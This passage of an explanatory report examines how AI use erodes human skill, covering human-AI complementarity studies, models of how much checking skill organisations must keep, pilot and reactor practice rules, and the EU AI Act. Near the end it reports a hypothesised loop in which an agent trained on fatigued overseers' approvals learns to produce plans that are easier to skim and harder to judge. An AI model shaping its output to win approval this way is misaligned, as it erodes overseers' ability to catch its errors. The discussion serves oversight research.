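In all of these tests, people did the task themselves rather than checking finished AI work for errors, which is closer to what a doctor or programmer will have to do. A design could preserve people's unaided skill and still leave them trusting the AI too much to use that skill, as happened in the radiology experiments.

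### Designs that people dislike

A design that preserves skill is not much use if people avoid it. Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing lowers people's opinion of a system, and that people generally dislike getting advice after they have decided. In their own experiment, people who had to choose first felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI than people who saw the same kind of explanation before choosing. A busy clinician who resents the extra step could type the first diagnosis that comes to mind, so the step would add delay without making the clinician think.

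Contrastive explanations may be easier to introduce because they don't add a step. Another option is a small deterrent to asking for help. This does little harm when people are asking about fractions, but an employer would have to be careful with it because discouraging a clinical officer from checking a child's dose could be dangerous.

Liu and colleagues call features such as Socratic questioning or limits on use "band-aids" and doubt they can do much, because people will still be tempted to ask for the answer. They want developers to build assistants that value a person's long-term ability. The Tennessee experiment suggests giving people a reason to want more than the answer instead. Most clinicians and programmers will still have the AI for their next task, so an employer who wants them to learn from it may have to create that reason.

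## If AI is more accurate alone, what is human skill still for?

An employer who pays to preserve staff skill usually expects the staff to stay involved in decisions. The best argument against this is that staff can make the decisions worse. If an AI alone gets 90% of cases right and a doctor using it gets 85% (invented numbers), patients are better off with the AI alone, and preserving the doctor's skill is worth the cost only if the skill has some other use.

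*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when they were more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

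In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, the bird result is an argument for human skill. But people who only maintain their present skill won't stay ahead of an AI that improves every year.

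Most of those experiments used simpler AI than today's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to give each X-ray to either the person or the AI.

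*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings, each by one clinician of one case, in four settings with chest X-rays and two with possible melanomas. Clinicians and the AI gave probabilities and scored 1 minus the squared error, so a clinician who gave an 80% chance to a condition the patient had would score 0.96. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. The gain over clinicians alone was 0.07 to 0.08 for melanoma but less than 0.02 for X-rays, and in two of the X-ray settings it could easily be chance. The AI alone outscored clinicians who used it by 0.014 to 0.033.

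The six settings come from only two studies, so they are weaker evidence than six separate studies would be, and the X-ray data appear to be from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Both studies also used reading tests rather than everyday care. The Swedish screening trial took place in everyday care, but it had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't settle the question.

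The experiments may also understate what people can contribute after practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, and only ten papers included any feedback on which answers were right. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (by 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). It fell short by 0.31 when they got explanations without feedback. No study varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain this gap.

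Even where AI is more accurate alone, that shows only that a person shouldn't make the final decision on every case. A radiologist could practise on old scans while the AI decides the new ones. Preserving the skill would then take time but wouldn't reduce accuracy, and the question would be whether anyone still needs it.

### When a person improves on the AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what complementarity requires. Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision. Leaving aside the few cases in which the clinician and the AI agree and the clinician then switches to the opposite answer:

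accuracy together − accuracy of AI alone = share of cases where the clinician rightly overrules the AI − share where they wrongly overrule it

accuracy together − accuracy of clinician alone = share of cases where the clinician rightly gives way to the AI − share where they wrongly give way

Clinicians working with an AI are more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone only if the clinicians are right more than half the time when they overrule the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when they give way to it. If the AI alone is more accurate than the clinicians alone, the first condition is enough.

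Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical datasets, some of which used a simulated AI. The last two columns below come from their counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Clinician kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Clinician kept a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
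| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI alone in the last three rows, where the clinicians were already at least slightly more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but the counts suggest that clinicians were ignoring good advice. In all four, they kept at least 84% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, but they also kept most of their wrong ones, perhaps because they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Making people decide first may protect their judgement but make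 their final answers less accurate.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. The person is right and the AI wrong in 4% of cases (0.80 × 0.05), and the reverse in 19% (0.20 × 0.95). To improve on the AI, the person must be more than 19/4, or about 4.8, times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong, in cases where the two disagree. The spinal X-ray group, seven orthopaedists reading 12 images, had a ratio of 4.7, by far the best in the table. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is about 25. Training the person to 90% accuracy would help by lowering it to 11, but hardly anyone could be that selective.

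In the coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), however, AI did worse alone than with people. The benchmark gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates tasks that included vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. The agent alone passed 0.67% of its attempts, people alone passed 18.89%, and people with the agent passed 31.11%. But the researchers accepted a type of task only if AI models almost always failed it, so the agent's score was bound to be near zero. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone. The benchmark shows that people can add a lot where AI fails, but not how often that happens in ordinary programming.

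### Notebooks, calculators and open surgery

Some people would say that testing a doctor without AI is the wrong test. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's thinking if it is reliably available, easy to use and trusted without checking. Their example is Otto, who has a failing memory and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. On this view, taking away Otto's notebook is like damaging another person's memory, and we learn little about a doctor who normally has AI by testing them without it.

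*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contains a good reply. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people need to check an AI's output, so an AI that someone uses well fails the third condition for counting as part of their mind. This reply will weaken if AI becomes reliable enough to trust without checking. Until then, a clinic needs to know what its doctors can do when the AI is wrong, whether or not it counts as part of their minds.

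The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert treat relying on tools for mental work as a trade-off. Writing a shopping list helps people now but makes them less likely to remember the items later. This trade-off is often worthwhile, and people have always made it. But they often decide what to hand over based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities, so a doctor being happy to rely on AI doesn't show that the trade-off is worthwhile.

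Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, expect doctors to benefit from AI as mathematicians did from calculators, by dropping routine work and moving on to harder problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. But calculators almost never get the arithmetic wrong. The usual error is a mistyped number, which people can catch by estimating the answer, so estimation is still useful after they give up long division.

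Medicine has also dropped skills before. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. The technology improved until it could handle many of those complications, and Chehade says that "15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly".

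This is a good argument against preserving every old skill forever, but it also includes a gap of 15 or 20 years in which some patients needed a surgeon who could still operate the old way. A surgeon can usually see that a keyhole operation has gone wrong because the patient is bleeding, whereas a radiologist gets no such signal when an AI misses a cancer.

Practice also takes time that doctors could spend on something else. Oettl and colleagues would like them to spend it on patients, complex reasoning and surgical skill. So far, AI has freed less time than one might hope. In a trial they describe with 238 physicians, one AI note-taking tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and another made no significant difference. But reading old scans for practice still takes doctors away from patients, so a hospital should be able to say what the skill is for.

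Oettl and colleagues also claim that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once AI fully automates a task. This seems backwards, because the loss of skill matters most while doctors still have to catch the AI's errors, as they do now, and much less once the AI needs no supervision.

### Could a second AI or a delay do the same job?

Which human skills to keep depends on the reason for keeping them, and an organisation can sometimes meet the same need more easily in another way. It could use a second AI, or postpone the decision until an expert or better evidence is available.

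Because someone has to do the whole task alone when the AI is down, outages are a reason to keep unaided skill, but mainly for urgent tasks in places without a good backup. A screening mammogram can wait until the next day, but a child having a seizure in a Nairobi clinic needs treatment immediately. A second AI from another company would cover many failures, but if the internet connection went down, the clinic would need a model that runs on its own computer.

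Unusual cases are harder to hand over. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A clinician may likewise know something the AI doesn't, such as how ill a patient looks. Often the clinician can tell the AI, and needs only the skill of noticing what matters. If the AI's training data didn't include this kind of case, a second AI trained on similar data may fail in the same way. Waiting for a specialist works well only if someone recognises that the patient needs one.

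People can also provide independent evidence, even when they are less accurate than the AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people recruited online to judge 3,957 items, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

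A second AI could supply much of this benefit, but probably not all of it. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated more with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41). On a subset of items, always picking the better of the two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for always picking the better answer between people and either model.

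However, the methods that Shi and colleagues tried for deciding whom to believe did, on average, 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source. They had also picked tasks that were difficult for AI models. On work that an AI nearly always gets right, people would have far fewer errors to correct.

Someone also has to decide what the AI should aim for. A second AI can check whether a treatment plan meets a stated goal, but it can't settle whether a patient would rather live longer or stay at home. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* separates setting goals from checking results, and suggests that only the skill of checking clearly needs practice to survive. Setting goals may need practice too, since a doctor who has never managed a difficult recovery may not know which questions to ask the patient. But that takes experience with patients much more than the ability to read a scan.

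Accountability is a weaker reason to preserve human skill than it sounds. If a doctor signs off on each decision, patients have someone to blame, but this protects them only if the doctor can tell a good decision from a bad one. Green surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security. A law could instead make the hospital or the developer responsible for the AI's mistakes, as it might for a faulty scanner.

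Accountability does require someone who can find out what went wrong. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside auditing systems before release and monitoring them in use. Investigators can spend weeks on a case and use other AIs to help. A health system needs some people with this skill, but not every clinician needs it.

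### Can people still check the best systems?

People can check some of what AI systems produce. In Shi's study, people without help were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. They also recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans when an agent's steps were written out in detail, although they weren't experts.

AI help made people worse at catching the AI's errors. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw Sonnet's three best answers with a short reason for each. With a different method, in which Gemini split the task into parts, people's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed with either method (61.7% and 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without help), because people did better on the items the models got right. The comparison wasn't properly randomised, but the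 result is similar to what happened when radiologists used AI to read mammograms.

Longer work is harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and want people to supervise the agent while it works. That would take much more of their time, and an agent may take more steps in an hour than anyone can follow.

Another approach is to have AIs argue with each other while a person or a weaker model judges. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which such debates raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. But the debaters in that experiment had information that the judges lacked, and the benefit shrank or disappeared in other settings. None of these studies tested experts reviewing long projects done by the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know how many serious errors experts would find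 in that work.

Much depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it.

| What the AI produces | What a person has to do to check it | Easier than doing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| A box around a possible polyp | Look at that spot | Yes |
| A mammogram with nothing marked | Search the whole image | No |
| A diagnosis with reasons | Weigh the symptoms and look for alternatives | Often not |
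| A program that passes its tests | Know what the program is for and think of cases the tests miss | Often |
| A formal proof that software has verified | Confirm that it proves the intended statement | Yes, usually by far |

The first two rows matter most for medicine. If a hospital's doctors kept only the skill of reviewing the AI's findings, they would catch its false alarms but miss the cancers it overlooked.

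Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, found that people who knew the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, while people proficient in coding did not have the same advantage. This is a correlation, and people may need some coding skill when the agent gets stuck. But it suggests that an accountant who knows the tax rules could oversee some tax software better than a programmer who doesn't.

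Employers should therefore be willing to let people lose a skill that isn't needed to judge the results. They should be much more careful with tasks such as reading mammograms, where finding what the AI missed takes the same skill as doing the work. Even there, a person doesn't have to read every scan. Skilled readers could read a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, and the hospital could count the cancers that appear in the years after an all-clear. The count would come too late for the women whose cancers the AI missed, but it would show whether the AI was missing more than it used to.

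## How much checking skill must an organisation keep?

A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch what an AI misses has to decide what share of those misses they should catch, and how long they must be able to keep doing so if the AI fails. Gan and Gan offer a way to work this out. They model an organisation whose staff look for one kind of error, such as a missed cancer or a software bug, with help from an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable.

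The model measures evidence in squared d′, the square of the sensitivity index, which adds up across independent sources:

total evidence = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is what people without training in the task can tell, which is 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example. Human skill is what training and practice add. If people raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases, then:

share of errors caught = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

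The function Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With the baseline alone, people catch 12.6% of errors.

Each extra unit of evidence helps less than the one before, so skill adds less when the checker is good. By this formula, an untrained group with no checker catches 12.6% of errors, and training that adds one unit of skill raises that to 29.9%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25 units, the same training raises the group's catch rate from 47.5% to 58.9%. With a strong checker that contributes 16 units, the rate rises only from 99.1% to 99.4%, so the staff's skill adds almost nothing until the checker fails.

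In each period, the organisation chooses how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to buy. Practice is expensive because people are slower than the AI. Without practice or training, staff lose 15% of their skill per period. The checker is down a fifth of the time on average, usually for several periods in a row. The organisation pays for all the harm from missed errors and knows that skill fades, so it has no reason to be careless.

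The table shows what it does after the checker has worked for a long time. The results are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs as an illustration rather than estimating them from data.

| Checker's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught with the checker | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
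| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the strongest raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. The organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately, so the gap in detection after failure shrinks from about 53 percentage points to 6 within ten periods.

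The strongest checker can still be the better choice. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During the failures alone, it misses 41.3% with the strongest and 23.0% with the weakest. The strongest checker's overall advantage shrinks if errors are more common when the checker is down, as they might be if a software update both disables the checker and introduces bugs.

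### When skill and the checker reinforce each other

The result requires each extra unit of evidence to help less than the last. In the model, this is always true if the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. With a stricter limit, people can flag only the most blatant cases. A little evidence may not make many errors blatant enough to flag, so further evidence can help more than the first did.

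Suppose the limit on false alarms is 1%. Without a checker, one unit of skill raises detection from 3.4% to 11.3%, a gain of about 8 points. With a weak checker that contributes one unit itself, the same unit of human skill raises detection from 11.3% to 20.4%, a gain of about 9 points. Skill is slightly more valuable with the checker, so improving the checker could give the organisation a reason to train people more. This can happen only while people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors. If untrained people using the checker would catch at least half, a better checker reduces investment in skill, whatever the limit on false alarms. A checker good enough for a hospital to consider cutting back on practice probably meets that threshold.

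Skill and a checker can also reinforce each other in ways the model leaves out, for example if only an expert can interpret the checker's output. Gan and Gan suggest looking at whether the checker improves skilled people's performance more than unskilled people's. If it does, their result may not apply.

More seriously, the model covers only failures that people know about. A failure nobody notices could be worse than a broken connection, since the UK mammography readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they worked without it. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker by itself on new cases from current work, which would show if it had got worse. Staff could start working without it only once they knew this.

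### Training that arrives too late

A plan to retrain people after the checker fails does nothing for the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose the organisation needs 1 unit of skill, staff lose 10% of their skill per period, and new training starts to count four periods after the failure. Staff have to make the present decision and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start with exactly 1 unit, they will have 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 unit left for the last of the four decisions, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. In general:

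starting skill = required skill / q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. The required reserve grows quickly with this delay. If training took effect only after 12 periods, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2 units.

To catch half of all errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, people need 2.46 units of skill above the baseline. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 3.37 units, which is enough to catch about 60%. So if staff must catch at least half of the errors throughout the wait for training, they need to be catching about 60% on the day the checker fails.

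The organisation can keep less skill in reserve if people already in training will finish in time, if the failure is sure to be short, or if working without the checker restores skill. The last is plausible for a radiologist, who would read every scan unaided from the first day, although one who never learned which readings were right might not improve much. A department whose most experienced readers are about to retire needs a larger reserve, because they will take their skill with them.

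The 10% and the four periods are hypothetical. A hospital would have to estimate its own rate of skill loss from repeated tests without the AI, and could estimate the delay from how long its trainees take to become competent.

### The cheapest policy and a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that minimises its expected costs gives little weight to an unlikely failure. It could instead require that staff always be able to catch half of the errors without the checker, however unlikely the failure is. In Gan and Gan's example, this rule adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because the cheapest policy already meets it. With the strongest checker, it adds 15% to costs.

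That is not a reason to avoid the strongest checker. Errors, practice and training together cost 1.203 per period with the intermediate checker and 0.701 with the strongest. Adding the guaranteed minimum as a backup raises the second figure to 0.807, which is still a third less than the first. These figures exclude the price of the checker itself.

An organisation may still choose not to pay for the backup, especially if other people bear most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. Making it liable for the rest of the harm would correct this, but wouldn't guarantee the minimum. With the strongest checker, even an organisation that bears all the harm lets detection fall to 21.5%.

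A minimum is also practical because nobody has to estimate how often a rare failure will happen. Average uptime is a poor guide to how much skill to keep, because two checkers can each be down 20% of the time, one for scattered single periods and the other for long stretches. In the model, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 at any time if failures are scattered. If they come in long stretches, it is worth 1.98 while the checker is working and 4.38 once it has failed.

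During a failure, people can also catch more errors by flagging more cases. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases rather than 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. A breast screening programme that did this would recall four times as many healthy women, which might be workable for a week but not for a year. An organisation may need little or no reserve of checking skill if a second checker or a delay would be enough.

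### Reactor shifts and landings

US regulators already set practice floors, which are minimum amounts of recent practice for keeping a qualification. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to duty.

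Operators also have to pass a written examination and a yearly operating test. They practise many operations and emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. These include a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and the malfunction of an automatic control system every two years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a shift if the operator holds a post that requires a licence and carries out its duties. A quiet shift counts as much as one with an emergency, so shifts alone don't show that an operator could handle a failure. The yearly test is much better evidence of that.

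For one class of reactor, the regulator requires operators to take regular examinations but not to work a fixed number of shifts. The rules, in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, cover "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which, judging by the name, depend less on people to limit an accident. Each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient. If an operator fails an examination, the plant must take them off duty until they have had any necessary retraining and passed.

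Airline pilots have a simpler floor. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires them to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly, or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient. The floor therefore tests skill only in pilots who have lapsed, although all airline pilots also take separate proficiency checks.

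Neither regulation includes a reason for choosing seven shifts or three landings. There is some evidence that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show how much practice is enough.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed a rise in manual flying errors, it issued advice instead of setting another minimum requirement. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when their workload is low, but does not specify how much.

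Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis had confirmed this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of those restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

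The auditors also found a weakness in the proficiency checks. A pilot who carries out evaluations for the FAA told them that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot could therefore pass a check without showing much unaided skill.

Asking pilots how much they practise would not have shown whether they could fly well enough by hand. In a 2010 study that the auditors describe, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores on manoeuvres using basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

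The FAA later went beyond advice and made a rule, which airlines have had to follow since 2019. It requires pilots to train in flying arrivals and departures by hand, and examiners to evaluate them on it.

### The wrong kind of practice

Pilots may need to practise other skills more than take-offs and landings. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic guidance off. As a group, the pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, apart from some rustiness.

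The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

The researchers also disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments, then introduced faults. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but only nine of the 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, and 12 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

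This study can't show that automation caused the problems, because it didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Forgetting is still a reasonable explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in the older method and none had kept it up. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the test also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have stopped following the flight when the computer navigated, and so lost practice in thinking about it. Another possible explanation is that these pilots were less attentive in general.

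A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe in their 2014 study supports the idea that physical and mental flying skills fade at different rates. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their physical skill but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and tracking their position. US rules in 2014 reflected this difference. A pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but lost the right to fly on instruments after six months.

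If these findings are right, the 90-day minimum for airline pilots mainly protects the skill that fades most slowly. A hospital could make the same mistake by requiring doctors to do a set number of colonoscopies without AI, when they need practice at finding the flat lesions that the AI tends to miss.

Practice on a few familiar problems may not help much either. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the faults no better than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues think this may be because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A hospital that plants errors in its training cases should therefore keep changing the errors.

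### Accountants who lost their software

An organisation that doesn't test people without their tools may find out what they have forgotten only when the tools are gone. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, the company had used specialised software to account for its fixed assets (long-lasting property such as equipment), including how much value they lost each year. In 2015 it replaced the software with a more general system. Its accountants then had to do many of the calculations in a spreadsheet, and found they had forgotten how to do some once-routine tasks.

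Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) give a fuller account of the case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They conclude that the accountants, and therefore the company, could no longer carry out the process without the software. They argue that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is running. One accountant said that people with automation don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things".

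The evidence comes from interviews after the change, not from tests of skill. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the old software, two of whom worked directly on fixed assets. Some of the disruption would have happened even if nobody had forgotten anything, because the calculations take longer by hand and everyone had to learn a new system. But the accountants did have to relearn parts of the work, and the slowdown from losing the software can't explain that.

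The case also suggests that Gan and Gan's model may be optimistic. In the model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and decides how much to accept, whereas the Finnish company apparently didn't know it had a decision to make. The company was also in a better position than a clinic whose AI suddenly fails, because it had chosen to change its software and could have prepared.

Outside help might not have been a reliable backup, because the company that sold the old software also advised its customers on accounting for fixed assets. A customer that gave up the software could have lost its adviser too. A hospital that expects its AI supplier to help during a failure should consider whether the same problem could leave it without both the AI and the supplier's help.

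### Duties to be competent

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers competence but not how to maintain it. Gan and Gan explain that Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

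The Act doesn't specify how these people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without part of the system. Suppose a hospital gives the job to a radiologist who qualified before AI and never tests them again. The radiologist had the necessary competence at the start, and it isn't clear when the hospital would be breaking the law.

Some hospitals are acting on their own. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Such scrutiny is a sensible start, but only testing the trainees later without the tool would show what they had failed to learn.

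Other hospital leaders are still asking which skills to preserve. Tanner quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, who says that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asks "what are the skills that we need to retain?" A hospital has to know which skills it needs before it can set a useful minimum level for them.

### Which rules test skill?

| Rule or advice | Minimum practice | Test of skill |
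|---|---|---|
| US power reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Written examination and yearly operating test |
| Operators of "self-reliant-mitigation" reactors | No fixed number | Regular examination |
| US airline pilots' 90-day rule | Three take-offs and landings | Only for pilots who have lapsed; proficiency checks are separate |
| FAA's 2013 advice | Encourages manual flying, with no amount | Recommends covering it in proficiency checks |
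| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None specified | None specified |

Of these, the rules for power reactor operators come closest to what an organisation using AI would need. They require operators to keep in practice, take regular tests and train for the failure of automatic systems.

A count of hours is easy to collect and better than nothing, but it becomes less informative when people work with AI. A radiologist could read thousands of mammograms a year with an AI and get little practice at finding the cancers it misses. A rule requiring AI users to work a minimum number of hours would have to specify hours with the AI off.

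Counting staff can be just as misleading, because a review may depend on several skills. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, so it seemed to have plenty of capacity. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32%, so the average number of submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

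Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check automated work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the AI, take regular tests without it on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would base the minimum on the share of errors it needs people to catch, rather than pick a number of hours.

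A breast screening programme could, for example, decide that its readers must catch at least half of the cancers the AI misses. It could give them old mammograms to read without the AI each month and test them every year. If the group's results came close to the minimum, the programme would give them more mammograms each month. It should be more careful about acting on one reader's result, because individual scores are imprecise.

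## Can retained skill be a training and testing objective for assistants?

An employer can protect skill by making staff practise without the AI, and a developer could also build an assistant that leaves its users more skilled. Most training instead rewards models for answers that people like at the time. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a "short-sighted" collaborator that gives instant, complete answers and refuses only for safety reasons.

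Users' approval is a poor guide to the skill they retain because they often can't tell how the help has affected them. The medical students who repeated more of a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it also tended to rate it as more helpful. People also tend to dislike deciding before they see the AI's advice, even though this reduces over-reliance. A developer who rewards only high ratings may therefore train an assistant to drop the features that protect users.

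### Training on tired people's approval

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose an AI agent asks an overseer to approve a plan. A fresh overseer reads the plan and sometimes refuses, but one who has already approved dozens that day accepts it because it sounds fluent. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version produces plans that are easier to skim, with confident summaries and less detail, so overseers get even less practice at judging them.

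Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop, and the evidence for its steps varies a lot.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less carefully after long use | Good evidence that people skim and over-rely, but less that this gets worse over time |
| Developers reward approval | Human feedback is a common part of training, and companies often judge agents by how often users disapprove |
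| Training on approval makes output easier to approve but harder to judge | People prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, but the effect of tired overseers is untested |
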